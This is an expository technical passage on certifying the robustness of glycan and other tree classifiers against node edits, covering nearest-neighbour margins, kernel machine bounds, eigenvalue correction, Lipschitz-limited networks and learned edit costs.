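Laboratories usually identify glycans by mass spectrometry, and Coff and colleagues describe annotating the results as painstakingly manual. An annotator can confuse sugars that have the same mass, such as mannose and galactose, which relabels a node. Many database entries are also incomplete. Kitani and colleagues started from 244,842 entries and discarded all those with unknown parts. Where an entry gave two possible positions for a bond, they kept both versions as separate glycans.

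A certificate is useful for glycan entries with unknown sugars. If two sugars are unknown, any two ways of filling them in differ by at most two relabellings. A classifier with a certified radius of two on one completed version therefore gives the same answer for all of them. With 29 possible labels there are only 841 versions, so a researcher could also run the classifier on each one. The certificate becomes more useful as the number of unknown sugars grows, provided its radius is at least that number.

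But a single edit can change what a glycan does. The antigens of blood groups A and B differ in one sugar at the end of a branch, and the group O antigen lacks that sugar. Relabelling the sugar turns A into B, and deleting it turns either into O. A blood group classifier certified against one edit to an A antigen would therefore have to give all three the same label. Coff and colleagues note more generally that antibodies and enzymes can bind to specific arrangements of sugars.

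*On the Robustness of AlphaFold*, a 2023 study of protein folding, lets an attack replace parts of a protein only if the new sequence is biologically similar to the original according to standard substitution tables. A comparable test for glycans would need a table of sugar replacements that preserve the property being predicted, and the table would probably differ between properties.

### A certificate from the triangle inequality

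A nearest-neighbour classifier gives a tree x the label of the closest tree in its reference set. Let a be the distance from x to the nearest reference tree with that label, and b the distance to the nearest one with any other label. Fewer than (b − a)/2 node edits cannot change the answer:

1. An attacker makes k edits to x, producing z. The distance between x and z is then at most k.
2. By the triangle inequality, z is at most a + k from the reference tree that was closest to x.
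3. Every reference tree with another label was at least b from x, so it is at least b − k from z.
4. If a + k is less than b − k, the nearest tree to z still has the original label. This holds whenever k is less than (b − a)/2.

Suppose the nearest tree with the original label is a = 3 edits away and the nearest tree with any other label is b = 10 edits away. The limit is (b − a)/2 = 3.5, so the certified radius is three. After three edits, the nearest tree with the original label is at most six edits away, and every tree with another label is at least seven away. After four edits, the first bound rises to seven and the second falls to six, so the predicted label could change.

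*Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) proves this bound for any distance that obeys the triangle inequality. Earlier work had proved it only for certain distances between vectors. The 2022 paper's experiments are on images, where it also uses the geometry of the space to obtain larger radii. Those improvements do not carry over to trees because trees have no such geometry.

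The same argument works for a vote among several neighbours. With two classes and five neighbours, a becomes the distance to the third-nearest tree with the winning label, and b the distance to the third-nearest tree with the other label. A single mislabelled reference tree close to x then cannot ruin the certificate.

Voting among neighbours may be only slightly less accurate than a support vector machine using the same distances. In the 2018 experiments, voting was right on 92.5% of Leukemia glycans and the support vector machine on 93.0%. On Cystic the figures were 68.8% and 71.9%. Voting's certified accuracy cannot exceed its ordinary accuracy, and nobody seems to have published how far below it falls. The gap would be easy to measure on Leukemia, which has only 97,461 pairs of trees to compare.

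The radii are unlikely to be large. Two N-glycans with ten sugars each are at most ten edits apart, because all N-glycans share a five-sugar core. If x and the nearest glycan with another label are such a pair, the certified radius is at most four, even if x is in the reference set. Radii would probably be even smaller on the tests that GlycanGT used, which separate training and test glycans by their structural motifs and so tend to increase a.

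Paaßen's closeness rule requires an altered tree to stay closer to the original than to trees with other labels. Using this rule would make the classifier look better than it is. If the original is in the reference set, the classifier gives the original's label to every altered tree that passes the rule, so no attack can succeed, even if the edits change the glycan's biological properties.

### Kernel machines

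For two classes, a kernel machine's score is

s(x) = Σ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ) + c,

where αᵢ is the weight of training tree xᵢ, c is a constant, and the sign of s(x) decides the label. With the RBF kernel, the similarity k is exp(−d²/2σ²).

As the distance d grows, this similarity falls at a rate of (d/σ²) × exp(−d²/2σ²). The fall is steepest at d = σ, where the rate is e^(−1/2)/σ, or about 0.607/σ. One edit changes d by at most one, so it changes each similarity by at most 0.607/σ and the score by at most

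(0.607/σ) × Σ |αᵢ|.

If σ is 10 and the absolute weights add up to 5, one edit can change the score by at most 0.30, so a tree with a score of 1 has a certified radius of three edits. If the weights add up to 50, the limit is 3.0 per edit and the same tree has no certificate. Paaßen allowed weights up to 100 for a single training tree, so the bound could easily have been useless for those machines.

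A defender can tighten the guarantee by using the actual distances to the training trees. For each training tree, the defender takes the worst similarity possible after k edits, then adds up the results. Distant training trees matter little, because the similarity changes about 18 times more slowly at a distance of 3σ than at σ.

Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, similarly bounded each term separately for Gaussian kernels on vectors and called the result "not very tight". Such a bound assumes that the worst case for every training example can occur at once, although an edit that brings a tree closer to one training tree often brings it closer to similar ones, including some with the opposite label.

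### Why the eigenvalue correction breaks the bound

Training a support vector machine normally requires a table of similarities with no negative eigenvalues, meaning that the similarities could be inner products of vectors. Tree edit distance does not ensure this, so Paaßen used a "clip" correction, which sets the negative eigenvalues to zero and rebuilds the table.

The trees a(x, c, d), a(b, y, d) and a(b, c, z) are each one edit from a(b, c, d) and two edits from each other. The average distance is 1.5, and with σ = 1.5 the table of similarities has an eigenvalue of about −0.035. Clipping this eigenvalue to zero raises the similarity of a(b, c, d) to itself from 1 to 1.023 and lowers its similarity to each of the others from 0.801 to 0.791. Without a(b, c, z) in the set, the table would have no negative eigenvalue, and clipping would leave both similarities unchanged.

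A corrected similarity therefore depends on the whole set of trees as well as on the distance between two of them, and the limit of 0.607/σ no longer applies. Paaßen does not say how the experiments corrected the similarities of test trees. If the correction included the test trees, editing one of them could change the similarities among all the others.

A defender can avoid this by computing the correction once, on the training trees, and applying it to every new tree as a fixed projection P. The score is then Σ (Pα)ᵢ k(x, xᵢ) + c, which combines the original similarities with new weights Pα. The bound holds again if the defender computes it from the sum of the absolute values of the new weights.

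Paaßen and colleagues also tested the "goodness" classifier, which adds up weighted similarities of the form 2exp(−d) − 1. It needs no correction because the similarities do not have to behave like inner products. One edit can change each similarity by at most 1.26, and training penalises the sum of the absolute weights, which must be small for a certificate. With ordinary edit distances, this classifier had the lowest error on Leukemia (6.1%) and tied for the lowest on Cystic.

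### Limiting how fast a text network can change

A designer can limit how far one edit moves a neural network's scores, even though neural networks do not usually work from edit distances. *Certified Robustness under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) does this for text, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one character. Its method, LipsLev, is for convolutional networks, which turn each character into a vector, apply the same calculation to every short window of characters and add up the results.

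LipsLev measures changes between layers with a version of edit distance for lists of vectors. Deleting or inserting a vector adds its length to the distance, and replacing one adds the distance between the old and new vectors. LipsLev computes the largest factor by which each layer can multiply this edit distance. The product of these factors, called a Lipschitz constant, limits how much one edit can change the score. Abad Rocamora and colleagues divide each layer's output by its factor during training, so one edit can change the gap between two classes' scores by at most 1. If the correct class leads by 2.6, two edits cannot change the answer.

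The table gives percentages of test texts. For each data set, it shows results for the version of the network with the most certificates against one edit. The exact figures come from trying every possible edit.

| Data | Ordinary accuracy | Exact, one edit | Certified, one edit | Certified, two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG-News) | 74.8 | 62.1 | 38.8 | 13.9 |
| Film-review sentences (SST-2) | 69.7 | 45.2 | 18.7 | 1.8 |
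| Whole film reviews (IMDB) | 74.6 | 67.4 | 31.4 | 5.9 |
| Fake news | 98.0 | 92.0 | 91.3 | 75.3 |

LipsLev computes certificates quickly, taking about 0.01 seconds per text on AG-News, compared with 29 seconds for trying every possible single edit. But the certificates miss much of the networks' real robustness, except on fake news, where the test had only 50 texts. Limiting the Lipschitz constant also lowers accuracy considerably. On validation sentences from SST-2, the same design was 87.2% accurate with ordinary training and 66.6% with the limit, while always giving the more common answer would score 55.7%. Penalizing the Lipschitz constant during training did not solve the problem, because the resulting networks either had almost no certificates or were little more accurate than always giving the same answer.

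Longer texts were easier to certify, probably because each character matters less. If larger trees are also easier to certify, glycans would be harder to certify than programs.

### What a tree version would need

The distance between lists of vectors already has a counterpart for trees. Paaßen and colleagues give each label a vector. They count a deletion or insertion as the length of the label's vector, and a relabelling as the distance between the old and new vectors.

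The window is harder to handle. In text, a character belongs to a fixed number of windows. If each window in a tree network contains a node and its parent, deleting a node with 20 children changes 20 windows, so there is no fixed limit on how many windows one edit can change.

Using windows that each contain a node, its first child and its next sibling avoids this. Deleting b from a(b(c, d), e) removes b's own window and changes two others: the first child of a is now c, and the next sibling of d is now e. A deletion or insertion affects at most three windows, however many children the node has, and a relabelling affects at most two. If the network adds up the windows and each can contribute only a limited amount, one node edit has a limited effect on the score. This argument is untested, and the results on text suggest that such a network might lose considerable accuracy.

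A defender could also combine a network with a distance-based classifier. In *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) do this for images. Their network turns each image into a vector, which gets the label of the nearest prototype, a typical example of a class. They prove that if the network multiplies distances by at most L, and the label is safe within a distance ε of the vector, it is safe within ε/L of the input. The proof holds for any distance on the inputs, including tree edit distance. For trees, if ε is 6 and one node edit moves the vector by at most 2, three edits cannot change the label.

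However, their training does not guarantee the limit L. It adds random noise to each image and penalises the network if the vector moves too far, so a change in a direction the noise missed can still break the limit. On handwritten digits, the combined model kept about 52.9% accuracy under an attack that nearly always fooled the unconstrained models, but this test result is not a certificate. Training on random node edits would have the same weakness.

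### Learned edit costs

So far every edit has cost 1. Paaßen and colleagues instead learn the vectors that set the costs. Their method pulls each tree towards the nearest prototype of its own class and pushes it away from the nearest prototype of another class, which should reduce a relative to b. The table shows the resulting error rates on the glycan data.

| Classifier | Cystic, unit costs | Cystic, learned costs | Leukemia, unit costs | Leukemia, learned costs |
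|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 31.2 | 28.1 | 7.5 | 7.3 |
| Nearest prototype | 34.4 | 30.0 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Support vector machine | 28.1 | 29.4 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Goodness classifier | 28.1 | 24.4 | 6.1 | 6.3 |

Most of the changes are small, and the Cystic results vary by 7 to 13 points between test parts.

The certificate still holds with learned costs, but it now limits the total cost of the edits instead of their number. To convert this limit into a number of edits, the defender divides it by the largest edit cost. Suppose learning changes a from 3 to 1 and b from 10 to 12, and the largest edit cost becomes 4. Half the gap grows from 3.5 to 5.5, but this covers only one edit at the largest cost, whereas the certificate covered any three edits under the original costs. Doubling every cost would not change the number of edits covered, because the gap and the largest edit cost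 would both double.

Learning can also make some edits add nothing to the edit distance. On MiniPalindrome, most of the 24 node labels had learned vectors at or near zero, and four labels were enough to tell the classes apart. Inserting any number of nodes whose vectors are exactly zero doesn't affect the classifier. But the classifier then depends heavily on the remaining labels, such as the one for while loops, and an attacker who knows this will edit nodes with those labels.

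The costs must also obey the triangle inequality, or the proof fails. Costs computed as Euclidean distances between vectors always do. Costs that are learned directly, as in an older method, can violate it. The cosine distance that Paaßen and colleagues used for film reviews can also violate it, so the certificate would not apply to that version.

Evidence from vector data suggests that learning a distance for accuracy alone often narrows the margin. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020) compared learned distances with Euclidean distance in nearest-neighbour classifiers in *Provably Robust Metric Learning*. On handwritten digits, one learned distance reduced the error from 3.3% to 2.5%, but raised the error under the worst change of size 1 from 27.4% to 45.2%. Their own method, which trains the distance to increase the certified radius, had errors of 2.4% and 22.2%. *Towards Certified Robustness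 of Distance Metric Learning* (2020) also enlarges the region in which a training example's nearest neighbour keeps its label.

For trees, the equivalent would be to train the edit costs to increase (b − a)/2 divided by the largest edit cost. If biologists knew which sugar replacements were harmless, training could give those replacements low costs and keep the other costs high, so that the certificate covered many harmless edits but few that change the biology.
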